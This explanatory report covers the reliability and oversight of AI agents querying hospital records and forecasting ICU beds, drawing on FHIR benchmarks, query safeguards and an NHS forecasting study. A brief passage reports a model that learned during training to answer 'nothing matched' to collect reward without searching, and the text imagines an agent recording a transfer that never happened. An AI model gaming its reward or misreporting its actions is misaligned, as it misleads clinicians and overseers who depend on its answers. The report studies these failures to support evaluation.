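# Reliability and oversight of AI agents that act on hospital data systems, with ICU bed forecasting as the main example

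## How an AI agent works inside a hospital's data systems

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop: it plans, calls software tools, reads the results and decides the next step. In a hospital, most of those tools give it access to patient and administrative records. The goal might be to summarise a patient's chart or to predict whether the intensive care unit (ICU) has room for everyone who will need it today. Several American hospitals already use agents for summaries. The ICU question is harder, because a wrong answer can leave a critically ill patient waiting or cause an operation to be cancelled unnecessarily, and because an agent with enough permissions could change the operating list.

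### The record, the census and FHIR

The electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's main system for clinical notes, results, orders, admissions and bed movements. It also covers areas such as medications, imaging and billing. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* describes a search assistant that draws on all three, along with notes and orders. Epic, the largest American EHR company, holds 43.7% of the market for acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic's decisions about what agents can do therefore affect a large share of the country's hospitals.

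A unit's census is the number of patients occupying its beds at a given moment. When staff admit, move or discharge a patient, the hospital's administration system sends a short coded message to the pharmacy, the laboratory and other systems. *Patient Administration*, part of an older messaging standard from the health-data standards body HL7, gives each event a code: A01 for an admission that assigns a bed, A02 for a transfer and A03 for a discharge. Software calculates the census from these messages by starting with a known count, adding patients recorded as entering the unit and subtracting those recorded as leaving.

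In practice, an ICU bed can be physically empty and still be assigned to a patient. A patient who goes to the operating room for two hours keeps the ICU bed, because HL7 recommends the transfer message only for a real change of "census bed". Separate tracking messages record the temporary trip. Staff also correct mistakes, and IHE's *Patient Encounter Management [ITI-31]*, a specification for using these messages, includes messages that cancel an admission, a transfer or a discharge. A program that looks up the 06:00 census at noon may therefore get a different count than it got at 06:05.

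FHIR is the newer, common standard that software uses to read and write health records as typed resources. An Encounter resource stores information about a care visit (Microsoft, *Introduction to FHIR concepts and data model*), and a MedicationRequest stores a drug order. A system sends a transfer message once, when something changes, but a program can fetch an Encounter whenever it needs one. HL7 designed FHIR to coexist with the older messages, and it acknowledges that many healthcare settings need extensive local agreements on top of the standard. A query that finds every ICU patient in one hospital may therefore miss some in another.

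Hospitals control what any program can do with these records through two kinds of permission. Read access lets the program look up data, and write access lets it create or change entries, orders or bookings.

### What the loop adds

Hospitals had forecasting software long before they had agents. A conventional forecasting program takes a fixed set of inputs, runs the same calculation each time and produces a number. One current product is built around this kind of model. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes a "pressure forecast" that combines past hospital data with live inputs to project capacity shortages up to three days ahead, while a companion model recalculates each patient's likely discharge day every hour. The designers chose the inputs to such a model in advance, and the model does not look up other data when its answer seems odd.

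A chatbot can discuss many topics, but it only takes a prompt and returns text. Kantor (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research*, treats each chatbot reply as a single run of the model and says an agent's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of runs, most of which the user never sees.

Kantor also separates the model from what he calls the harness, the ordinary software around it. The model only generates text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, which the harness carries out. The harness also manages permissions, memory and logs, so a hospital can restrict an agent through the harness as well as through the agent's instructions.

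For a question about ICU beds the loop might run as follows.

1. The harness gives the model the question, its standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use.
2. The model drafts a plan and requests the first tool, perhaps a search for all current Encounters in the ICU.
3. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and returns the result to the model.
4. The model compares the result with the plan. If the search returned 26 patients for a unit with 24 beds, the sensible next move is another query, not a forecast.
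5. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task, stops, or passes the case to a person, which is called escalation.

A forecasting program can be one of the agent's tools. The agent chooses when to run it and with what inputs, but the program calculates the forecast.

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* defines an agent as a system that pursues an explicit goal, keeps track of context, selects actions and adapts them to intermediate results. Under this definition, software that only uses a language model in several steps or connects it to outside tools is not an agent, though vendors use the word more loosely.

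### A 24-bed unit at 06:00

A hypothetical ICU has 24 beds and, at 06:00, 22 patients. Three patients scheduled for surgery that day will need an ICU bed afterwards, and the manager on duty asks an agent whether the operations can go ahead.

The agent first queries the data to find who is in the unit, who is due to leave, and which operations need a bed. It can miscount at this step. For example, if it leaves out a patient who is in the operating room and will be back by eight, it counts 21 patients instead of 22 and one more free bed than the unit has.

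Next comes the forecast. Suppose the agent expects two urgent admissions and four departures by evening. Then

22 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 23,

and everyone fits. If only two patients leave, the total is 25 and the unit is one bed short. The whole answer turns on how many patients move out, which depends on their recovery and on whether the ordinary wards have room for them. Forecasting methods differ in how they handle this, but any of them can fail by giving a single confident number where a range would be honest.

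The agent then recommends a course of action, such as going ahead with all three operations, or starting two and holding the third until a patient leaves the ICU. This recommendation can be wrong even if the forecast is sound. For example, the agent might propose postponing surgery for the patient whose tumour can least wait, because it never retrieved the surgeon's note that is the only record of the urgency.

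If the hospital has given it write access, the agent can hold a bed, postpone an operation in the scheduling system, or request a patient's transfer to another unit. A small mistake can then have a physical result, such as a change to the wrong patient's booking.

Last, the agent records what it found and did. This record can be false even when the earlier steps went well. For example, the agent may record a transfer as requested when the request never went through, and the next shift will then count on a bed that nobody is about to free.

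These failures can compound, because each step acts on the errors of the step before. This is Kantor's main worry about agents. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real errors are not independent, and a later step sometimes catches an earlier mistake, so 77% is not an estimate for any actual system. Still, a good score on one step is weak evidence that the whole chain is reliable.

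### Why an ICU bed is hard to allocate

To be usable, an ICU bed needs a monitor, often a ventilator, and a specialised nurse, who typically looks after one or two patients at a time. If the invented unit has nurses for only 22 patients this morning, it is already full, even though the census shows two spare beds. An agent that reads bed movements but not the staff roster will overcount the available beds whenever the unit is short of nurses. According to Pennic, GE HealthCare's forecast accounts for staffing constraints, the number of inpatients, and requests from the emergency department and other hospitals.

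Errors in either direction can harm patients. If the hospital gives its last ICU bed to a surgical patient and someone with septic shock arrives an hour later, that person has to wait in the emergency department, where staff are less able to provide intensive care, or travel to another hospital. When a bed is held for an emergency that never comes, a patient who has fasted and arranged time off work goes home without an operation, and the surgical team may lose the morning. The agent therefore has no cautious default, because holding more beds protects urgent patients but makes cancelled operations more likely.

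### Informing, recommending and acting

A system can be an agent at any of three levels of autonomy. An informing agent tells the manager that the unit has 22 patients and will probably have 23 by evening. A recommending agent also suggests delaying the third operation, and an acting agent reschedules it.

Read access is enough for an agent that informs, and for one that recommends if it shows its advice on a screen and files nothing. An agent that acts needs write access. At the fifth step of the example, an agent that files its own summary in the record also needs some write access, even if it never changes a bed assignment or a booking, and other people will later rely on what it filed.

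People who write about governance are especially concerned about AI moving from recommending actions to taking them. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, written for the EHR vendors' association and a physicians' committee, give the example of a colonoscopy referral. A text-generating assistant might draft the scheduling message, while an agent could find the eligible patient, check the required information, offer appointment slots, book one and send the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flags a problem. They note that most regulation, including federal guidance on clinical decision support, still describes software whose output an expert weighs before anything happens.

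They also expect agents to do best at first in administrative work such as referral intake, where many actions are reversible. Postponing an operation is harder to reverse. A clerk can restore the booking in seconds, but by then the operating room may have gone to someone else.

### What hospitals run in late 2026

Most of the agents used in American hospitals provide information. Epic's first, released in November 2024, lets clinicians ask questions in ordinary language about data on whole groups of patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR*. According to the same article, Epic was still developing agents to predict capacity bottlenecks. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that early adopters were using Agent Factory, Epic's platform for hospitals to build and monitor their own agents, and that wide release would follow in 2027.

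In July, HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) described two of those early adopters. ECU Health, in North Carolina, has one agent that summarises charts for the nurses who handle transfers between hospitals and another that prepares summaries for discharge planning. Both tasks are relevant to ICU bed forecasting because transfers and discharges fill and empty beds. ECU Health says the transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has not hallucinated since it went live. The claim about hallucinations needs a method to support it, and HLTH reports none. A nurse who no longer reads the full chart is poorly placed to notice errors in the summary. At Advocate Health, a pharmacy agent summarises records, and other agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and patient messaging.

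Those last agents come closer to acting. *Epic unveils AI-powered scheduling tool for patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes another that does, an assistant that books appointments by text message. Epic said in May 2026 that some health systems had begun using it but did not name them. None of these deployed systems reserves ICU beds or postpones operations. The agent in the 24-bed unit combines abilities that hospitals have so far reported only in separate systems, or not at all.

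Much of the other news is about plans. GE HealthCare launched its 72-hour forecast in September 2026 and promised prioritised recommendations for charge nurses and managers, but Pennic reports that Duke Health and The Queen's Health Systems "will be" the first to implement it. The company says in AuntMinnie's *GEHC to collaborate with HI, NC health networks on hospital operations AI* that its older Command Center software supports nearly 500 facilities, but that figure doesn't measure how many hospitals use agents. *How HonorHealth Embeds Qventus AI Teammates to Automate EHR Workflows* (Pennic, 2026), also from September 2026, reports that HonorHealth has agreed to develop autonomous "AI teammates" with the software firm Qventus. Oracle, another large EHR vendor, lists agents for scheduling and waiting lists as planned.

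Outside agents may soon have more access to Epic's system. Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Epic intends to accept incoming connections through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI applications to data and tools. The executive who announced this in November did not specify which clinical and administrative functions the connections would expose. This matters for ICU beds because an agent that can access only the census can just provide information, while access to the operating schedule might allow it to act.

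Survey estimates of adoption vary widely. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* summarises research published in January 2026, in which 43% of responding senior executives at American provider organisations reported pilots or tests and 3% reported agents in live workflows. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* puts implementation at 19%, but its respondents, surveyed in late 2025, include insurers and technology firms. The research firm KLAS interviewed more than 3,000 people in 2025. Stricker reports for TechTarget that 17 of them mentioned agentic AI and one organisation reported active use. The 3% figure is the closest measure of what hospitals actually run, but it predates this year's Epic deployments and is probably too low now.

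Research on agents' performance in routine care lags behind even this modest use. Ardic's November review (2026) found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, and relatively little prospective evaluation in ordinary clinical practice.

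## Asking the database: tests of whether agents get the right answer

In the 24-bed unit, the agent starts by querying the record, and everything it does afterward depends on that step. Researchers measure this step with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. Most published scores are too low for a hospital to act on an agent's answer without checking it, and some make the agents look better than they are.

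### Staff questions and real records

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 2,931 questions about real, de-identified patient records in FHIR format. The records cover the 100 patients in the demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a public research database. The questions are based on a poll at a South Korean university hospital, in which doctors, nurses and administrative staff listed what they would ask an assistant that could read patient records. The agents only have to read data, whereas other benchmarks, such as *PhysicianBench* (2026), also have them place orders.

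One question asks when a patient's respiratory rate first measured below 23 on a given day. The researchers built it in four steps.

1. They took the question from an earlier dataset, where each question came with a matching query in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables. They kept only questions about a single patient that the FHIR records could answer.
2. They restored dates and spellings that the earlier dataset had altered, and told the agent what date to treat as today.
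3. They ran the SQL query on the original tables to get the answer, which was 02:00.
4. They changed the query to return every row behind the answer, and matched those rows to FHIR resources. This question needs a single Observation, the resource type for measurements.

About 24% of the questions had no matching data in the record, so their correct answer was empty. The researchers kept these questions because an agent in a hospital will also get questions like them.

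The fourth step lets the researchers score retrieval separately from the final answer. Recall is the share of the needed resources that the agent fetched, and precision is the share of the fetched resources that were needed. If a question requires two resources and the agent fetches 100 that include both, recall is 100% and precision is 2%. A language model then marks the final answer right or wrong. Its marks matched those of human markers on 97% of a sample of 500.

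With the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the results varied a great deal with the agent's design:

| Agent design | Recall | Precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no code | 58% | 41% | 22% |
| One search, then code | 58% | 41% | 33% |
| Repeated searches, no code | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| Repeated searches and code | 68% | 35% | 50% |

The two agents that could run repeated searches each found about 70% of the resources they needed, but one answered 20% of the questions correctly and the other 50%. The more accurate agent had a tool for writing and running code, so it could filter and count records instead of reading through them. About half of its advantage came from questions with an empty answer, of which it got 74% right, compared with 9% for the other agent.

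Three other models scored between 44% and 47% with the best design. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so 50% is not an upper limit on what agents can do now. No system exceeded 42% on *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), a similar benchmark, but it also tested small, older models, so that figure is not an upper limit either.

### How the answers go wrong

Many errors begin when an agent searches in the wrong place. When Lee and colleagues asked how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output, one agent searched the Procedure resources, found nothing and answered 0. The database stores those measurements as Observations, and the right answer was 68. Another agent searched for respiratory rate under a standard code and missed the reading because the database uses a local code.

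Agents also misread records they had found. A MedicationRequest can contain the drug's name, or it can point to a separate Medication resource that contains it, and agents often failed to follow the pointer. The best design answered only 14% of medication questions correctly. Another agent, asked how many times a patient had come to the hospital in the past year, counted an outpatient appointment and answered 2 instead of 1.

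A zero or a two is an ordinary result, so a user who does not know the record has no reason to doubt it.

The miscounted visit is the closest of these mistakes to a census error. The best design got 79% of the questions about Encounters right, well above its overall score, but each of those questions concerns one patient. FHIR-AgentBench leaves out questions about groups of patients because the searches were so slow that they would have taken up most of the testing time. Since a census counts a group, even a very high score on the benchmark would not show that an agent can count the patients in an ICU.

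### Training an agent on one server

Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, raised a small model's share of correct answers on this benchmark from 19.7% to 76.7%, measured on 424 validation questions. The model, Qwen3-8B, is an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It attempted each training question eight times, a second model marked the final answers, and the training made the steps in successful attempts more likely. In the same set-up, o4-mini scored 46.9%, and the best model without this training, the far larger GLM-5, scored 58.7%.

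The improvement is large but may not carry over to other hospitals. Knorr and colleagues trained and tested the model on one server, and they attribute the gain to the model learning that server's conventions. Another hospital would probably have to retrain it on its own data. The researchers also consider 77% well below what autonomous clinical use requires.

The trained model's mistakes were also consistent. When the researchers ran each question five times, at least one answer was right for 79.7% of the questions, barely more than the 76.7% average for a single run. Asking the same agent again would therefore reveal few of its errors.

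Early in training, the model learned to answer that nothing matched, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. That answer was correct for 110 of the 424 questions, so an agent that always gave it could score about 26% without opening a record.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

An agent that searches in the wrong place and finds nothing will still give the right answer when there is nothing to find. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Oracle Health AI, uses matched charts to distinguish these lucky answers from those reached by a proper search. Matched charts are versions of one synthetic patient's record that share a question and a correct search procedure, and differ only in the evidence that decides the answer.

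Suppose the question is whether the patient received a certain vaccine at their last completed visit. One chart has a record of a completed immunisation, which supports the claim. In a second chart, the same record has the status "not done", which refutes it. A third has no such record, so the evidence is insufficient, and a fourth has both records, which conflict. The patient and the question are the same in all four charts, so neither can explain why an agent handles the first chart correctly and fails on the third.

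The researchers made 18,000 tasks in this way from 225 synthetic patients. An agent achieves "strict success" only if it gives the right label, cites exactly the records that justify it and, when the task requires it, shows that its search was complete.

The main experiment kept the charts the same and changed only the wording. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did 3,600 tasks under two conditions. In one, the question referred to a "completed" visit. In the other, the agent was also told that FHIR gives such a visit the status "finished". With this hint, the share of exactly right answers rose from 61.5% to 73.0%, and strict success rose from 40.7% to 51.3% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 8.4 to 12.8 points).

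Although these totals improved with the hint, the agent's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 29.3% on the 900 tasks where the right label was "insufficient evidence".

The search logs suggest why. Without the hint, the agent found the relevant visit in 661 of the 900 tasks. In many of the others, it saw no evidence, so it reported that the evidence was insufficient and was marked correct. With the hint, it found the visit every time but often misinterpreted the records. Of the 226 tasks where a right label became wrong, 170 were ones where the agent had found the visit only with the hint. Accuracy barely changed in the tasks where it found the visit both with and without the hint. This comparison does not prove the cause, but it fits the idea that many of the correct answers without the hint were lucky.

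A second experiment with 48 new patients produced the same pattern in Luna and in a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra. With the hint, Terra's strict success rose from 35.9% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on missing evidence fell. The hint made little difference to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 64.1% without it and 65.6% with it. The absolute scores also depend on how strict the marking is. When Cuturrufo and colleagues accepted searches equivalent to the reference search, 1,301 failures became successes.

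The most encouraging result comes from edited charts of 74 real patients. When the researchers gave the agents the full rules for interpreting each status, strict success rose from about 63% to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra. Luna recognised missing evidence in 1 of 148 runs without the rules and in all 148 with them. The same rules determined the correct answers, so the result shows that the models can follow explicit instructions. It doesn't show that they can handle cases the instructions leave out. Still, a hospital can easily write down its own rules. It can also require an agent that reports "no patients are due to leave the ICU" to show where it looked.

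### When the agent should not answer

Some questions can't be answered from the database, and these are dangerous because a query will often return something anyway. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a patient's address when the database has no address field. The generated query fetches the place the patient was admitted from and labels it "address".

Another of their examples is the question of how many current patients meet "the high-risk criteria", which nobody has defined. The query counts everyone in the ICU who has no departure time. In the 24-bed unit it would return 22, and a manager could not tell that the query had left out the criteria.

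When the data cannot support an answer, the safe response is to decline to give one, which is called abstention. The agent can then ask what the user meant or pass the question to a person. It may need to do this when a manager asks "How many ICU beds are free?", because the manager may mean all unoccupied beds or only those with a nurse available.

Research on abstention in hospital databases draws heavily on the poll behind FHIR-AgentBench. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSQL*, collected 1,742 questions from 222 hospital staff and kept many that the database could not answer, such as when a patient's next check-up was due. Their system turned each question into SQL but did not run the query if the model's uncertainty while writing it was too high. In one of the two databases they tested, this raised the share of returned answers that were correct from 64% to 89%, while the share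 of answerable questions that the system got right fell modestly, from 95% to 91%. However, the researchers set the uncertainty cut-off knowing that a third of the questions were unanswerable, and a hospital would not know that figure in advance.

How valuable abstention is depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, built this into the scoring of a competition. A system earned one point for a correct answer, or for abstaining on an unanswerable question. It earned nothing for abstaining on an answerable question, and it lost *c* points for every wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question. The final score is the average over all 1,167 test questions, as a percentage. The organisers calculated it for several values of *c*, and the number of wrong answers follows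 from the differences between the scores:

| System | Wrong answers | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 1,167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 8 | 88.2 | 81.3 | −712 |
| AIRI NLP | 29 | 68.9 | 44.0 | −2,831 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 27 | 66.8 | 43.7 | −2,633 |
| Saama Technologies | 20 | 53.2 | 36.1 | −1,947 |
| Abstaining on every question | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, AIRI's system beats Saama's by almost 16 points. Saama's system made fewer mistakes, so it pulls ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the credit for about 20 correct ones. Above a penalty of about 100, a system that refuses every question beats even the winning system. A hospital therefore cannot say which system is best until it has decided how bad a wrong answer would be. A low penalty is reasonable for a chart question that a nurse will verify anyway. The penalty should be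 much higher for a count that decides who gets the last ICU bed, but if it is so high that refusing every question scores best, the scores don't help the hospital choose a usable system.

SCARE tests a different safeguard, a second model that reviews each query before it runs. The reviewer can keep the query, correct it, ask the user to clarify the question, or reject it. The benchmark has 4,200 cases, divided equally among correct queries, incorrect queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable ones.

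Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reviewer. When a separate step first classified the question, the reviewer caught 93% of unanswerable questions, up from 71% when the model did everything in one step, but the share of correct queries it preserved fell from 98% to 80%. It missed about two thirds of the ambiguous questions in both setups.

GPT-5 mini did better. Using a method that combined classification with repeated self-correction, it preserved 93% of correct queries and caught 89% of unanswerable questions and 69% of ambiguous ones. It fixed 68% of the incorrect queries. The rest stayed wrong, so a hospital also needs checks that do not depend on a model's judgement.

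### Twenty-two patients counted as 25

At 06:00 the 24-bed unit has 22 patients. To find the census, the agent combines two tables. One has a row for each ICU stay, and the other has a row for each bed a patient has occupied during a stay.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM icu_stays s
JOIN bed_transfers t ON t.stay_id = s.stay_id
WHERE s.out_time IS NULL;
```

The JOIN pairs each stay with every matching row in the transfer table. Nineteen patients have been in only one bed, so they produce one row each. The other three changed beds within the unit, so they produce two rows each. The query therefore returns 19 + (3 × 2) = 25. Replacing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT s.stay_id)` would give 22. SCARE includes a very similar error, a query that counts people once per admission.

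The simplest check is a capacity limit. A 24-bed unit should not have 25 patients, so the harness can reject the result and make the agent try again. This takes almost no effort, but it only works when the unit is nearly full. If the query had counted only two patients twice, the total would have been 24. The harness would have accepted it, and the manager might have postponed all three operations for lack of beds.

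A second, independent query would also catch that case. It could use the bed table alone to count the beds that currently have a patient assigned, which would return 22. The disagreement would show that at least one query is wrong. The results of Knorr and colleagues suggest that an agent that repeats the question will often repeat the mistake, so the second query has to use different tables or different logic. One team in the EHRSQL competition used a related method, answering only when three models agreed, and gave 9 wrong answers across 1,167 questions.

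The hospital can also check the agent's result against the ward's own count. If the charge nurse's handover list from 05:30 has 22 names and the agent reports 25 patients, the difference needs an explanation. Comparing names is better than comparing totals, because a duplicated patient and a missing one cancel out in a total.

The harness can run other checks on every query. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested software that confirms that returned records belong to the right patient, discards results that are not final, and fetches every page of a long response. Fetching every page matters for a census because an agent that reads only the first page will undercount patients, and checking the count against the capacity limit won't catch the error.

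One test of this software used 100 FHIR-AgentBench questions, each tried with five kinds of deliberate fault, for a total of 500 trials per model. With the software, correct answers rose from 89 to 130 for one small model and from 133 to 187 for another, while two other models showed no clear improvement. With a written checklist in the agent's instructions instead, the first two models answered 108 and 175 correctly. The differences between the software and the checklist were small enough to be due to chance.

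All of these checks can still miss an error in the record itself. Suppose one of the 22 patients leaves for an ordinary ward at 05:40, but nobody enters the transfer until 06:20. At 06:00 the unit has 21 patients, but the corrected census query returns 22 because it counts anyone without a departure time as present. Lee and colleagues use the same rule for current hospital patients in EHRSQL. The count of 22 is below the capacity limit. The second query also returns 22 because the bed table also lacks the transfer, and the 05:30 handover list has 22 names because the patient was still there.

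The mistake can lead a hospital to hold an operation unnecessarily. If two of the remaining patients leave by evening, the agent calculates 22 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 25 and advises holding the third operation, although the true figure is 24 and everyone would have fitted.

A query for recent vital signs might catch the late entry, because ICU monitors send readings frequently and this patient's readings from the unit would have stopped at 05:40. The same query would flag a patient who is only temporarily in the operating room, so somebody would still have to go and look at the bed.

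## Forecasting ICU beds: a surgical forecast tested in two NHS hospitals

The sum for the 24-bed unit was 22 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 23. An agent can look up the 22, but the three patients who will need a bed after surgery, the two emergencies and the four departures are predictions. Surgical demand should be the easiest of these to predict, because the hospital schedules operations days ahead. University College London Hospitals, a large NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals), tested a forecast of surgical demand on live data at three of its sites. The forecast did better than the trust's existing booking system at two sites and worse at the third.

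### The booking system and the model

Anaesthetists at the trust assess selected patients before surgery and record where each should go afterwards. Bed planners rely on those entries to know who will need intensive care, but staff had recorded a destination before the day of surgery in only 51% of cases. The booking system treats a blank as a decision against intensive care.

In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) tried to do better with information the trust holds on nearly every patient. They collected the records of 38,656 planned inpatient operations between May 2019 and December 2023. About one patient in six went to intensive care afterwards. They used these records to train models that estimate each patient's probability of going to intensive care after surgery. The models consist of many small decision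 trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

The forecast has two versions. CoreML uses 31 routine facts, such as the planned length of the operation, the surgical specialty, and the patient's age and blood results. FullML uses 38, including the destination that staff chose when booking the operation and their answers on the preoperative assessment form. The planned length of the operation matters most in both versions.

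The models learn from where patients went, even when they should have gone elsewhere. When an ICU is full, some high-risk patients recover on an ordinary ward and are recorded in the training data as not needing an ICU bed. Such forecasts may therefore understate need in the hospitals with the greatest shortage of ICU beds.

### Two tests with opposite results

Hunter and colleagues first tested the models on old records. They trained the models on the earliest 70% of operations, used the next 15% to choose between designs, and measured errors on the last 15%, from May to December 2023. Splitting the records by date prevents a model from learning about practices that began after its test cases.

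The research team then ran a prospective test in spring 2024, on operations whose outcome nobody yet knew. For three weeks the software read the live records every day and forecast demand up to three days ahead. Only the team could see the forecasts, and nobody acted on them. Running a system on live data in this way is called silent running. The test covered 710 operations, and 81 of the patients went to intensive care.

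The table gives the root mean square error, in beds, of forecasts made one day before surgery. This is the square root of the average squared daily error, so large misses count for more than small ones.

| Site | Test | CoreML | FullML | Booking system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old records | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| A | Live data | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| B | Old records | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| B | Live data | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
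| C | Old records | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| C | Live data | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

The booking system performed best at every site in the retrospective test on old records, and CoreML never beat FullML. On live data, CoreML beat FullML at every site and beat the booking system at sites A and C, which perform 72% of the operations. If the researchers had stopped after the retrospective test, they would have concluded that the trust did not need a model, or chosen the wrong one.

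Incomplete forms explain much of the reversal. The booking and assessment data were 85–95% complete in the old records but only 45–55% complete in the live records, because staff had not yet entered the rest. The retrospective test therefore gave FullML and the booking system information that was not in the record on the day before surgery. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90–95% complete in both tests, so CoreML's performance fell less.

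The three-week test covered about 16 weekdays, too few for the researchers to calculate confidence intervals for these errors, so a longer test might change the result at any of the three sites. Hunter and colleagues estimate that the improvement at sites A and C amounts to about 100 more correctly predicted bed requirements a year. That figure is hard to accept because a root mean square error is not a count of wrong predictions, and the estimate leaves out site B, where the model did worse.

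The researchers compared the model with what staff had entered in the EHR, which may have lacked decisions that some anaesthetists had already made. Hunter and colleagues think a clinician who reviewed a patient would probably predict better than the model, but the model can assess every patient. They also built a simple statistical forecast from the day of the week and the number of operations, but it was off by more than 4.5 beds at every site in the live test. The whole trust had only about five of these ICU admissions per weekday, so beating that forecast is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

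Other hospitals have used silent running for longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions and clinicians could not see its output. But hospitals have no agreed way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found that teams differ greatly in how they run them and what they measure. A hospital told that a product "passed silent running" should ask how long the trial lasted, whose data it used and what the product was compared with.

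Silent running also cannot show whether staff make better decisions when they see the forecasts, or whether patients then move through the hospital more smoothly. That requires a further prospective test in which staff act on the forecasts.

### From patient probabilities to a number of beds

On the day before surgery in the live test, the booking system had identified 61% of the patients who later went to intensive care, while CoreML flagged only 39%. CoreML raised fewer false alarms, since 74% of the patients it flagged did go, compared with 60% for the booking system. Despite missing more patients, CoreML could forecast the total number of beds needed better at two sites because the total doesn't depend on flags. A patient with a 30% chance of needing a bed falls below any sensible cut-off for flagging, but ten such patients will need about three beds.

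The method comes from earlier work at the same trust. In *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) combined each emergency department patient's probability of admission into a forecast of the number of admissions. The hospital's bed planners received the forecast by email four times a day.

Each patient has a probability *p* of needing an ICU bed, and the expected number of beds is the sum of the *p*'s. If the patients' outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing one patient's outcome doesn't change the probabilities for the others, the variance of the total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all patients. A patient who is certain to need a bed, or certain not to, adds nothing to the variance, and a patient with a *p* of 0.5 adds the most.

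Suppose that the 3 in the 24-bed unit's sum is really an average over eight patients on the operating list, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

mean = 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.0

variance = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.14

and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1.07 beds.

A program can find the whole distribution by adding the patients one at a time. With only the first patient, there is a 10% chance of needing no bed and a 90% chance of needing one. Adding the second gives a 2% chance of none (0.1 × 0.2), 26% of one and 72% of two. After all eight, the result is:

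| Beds needed | Probability | Chance that this many suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 37.1% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 22.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 98.9% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 100% |

A manager who sets aside three beds, the average, will run short on about 30% of such days. With four beds, that falls to about 8%.

The right number of beds to hold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a missing bed is four times as bad as an idle one, so their weights are 4 and 1. The fourth bed will prevent a shortage with probability 0.30 and stand idle with probability 0.70. Its expected benefit of about 1.2 exceeds its expected harm of 0.7, so the manager should hold it. A fifth bed would have an expected benefit of only 0.08 × 4 = 0.3 and an expected harm of 0.92. In general, the manager should plan for the percentile given by the weight of a missing bed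 divided by the sum of the two weights. Here that is 4/(4 + 1), the 80th percentile, which is four beds. The hospital has to choose the ratio of four to one because it can't be determined from the data, just as the hospital has to choose the penalty for a wrong answer to a database question.

If two emergency patients do arrive and four patients leave, four surgical patients will fill the unit exactly: 22 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 24.

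These calculations need calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. The AUROC, the most commonly reported measure of a medical model, does not test calibration. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who went to intensive care than to one who did not. Halving every probability on the list would leave the patients' ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the forecast would fall from 3 beds to 1.5.

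CoreML's AUROC fell only from 0.91 on old records to 0.88 on live data. Its calibration also got worse, particularly for patients with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7, who contribute most to the uncertainty in the total. For this reason, King and colleagues had judged their emergency models mainly by the accuracy of the probabilities. They also checked the totals by comparing observed admissions with the forecast distributions. A hospital can do the same with beds by checking that the number it sets aside at the 80th percentile is enough on at least 80% of days.

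### When many patients need a bed at once

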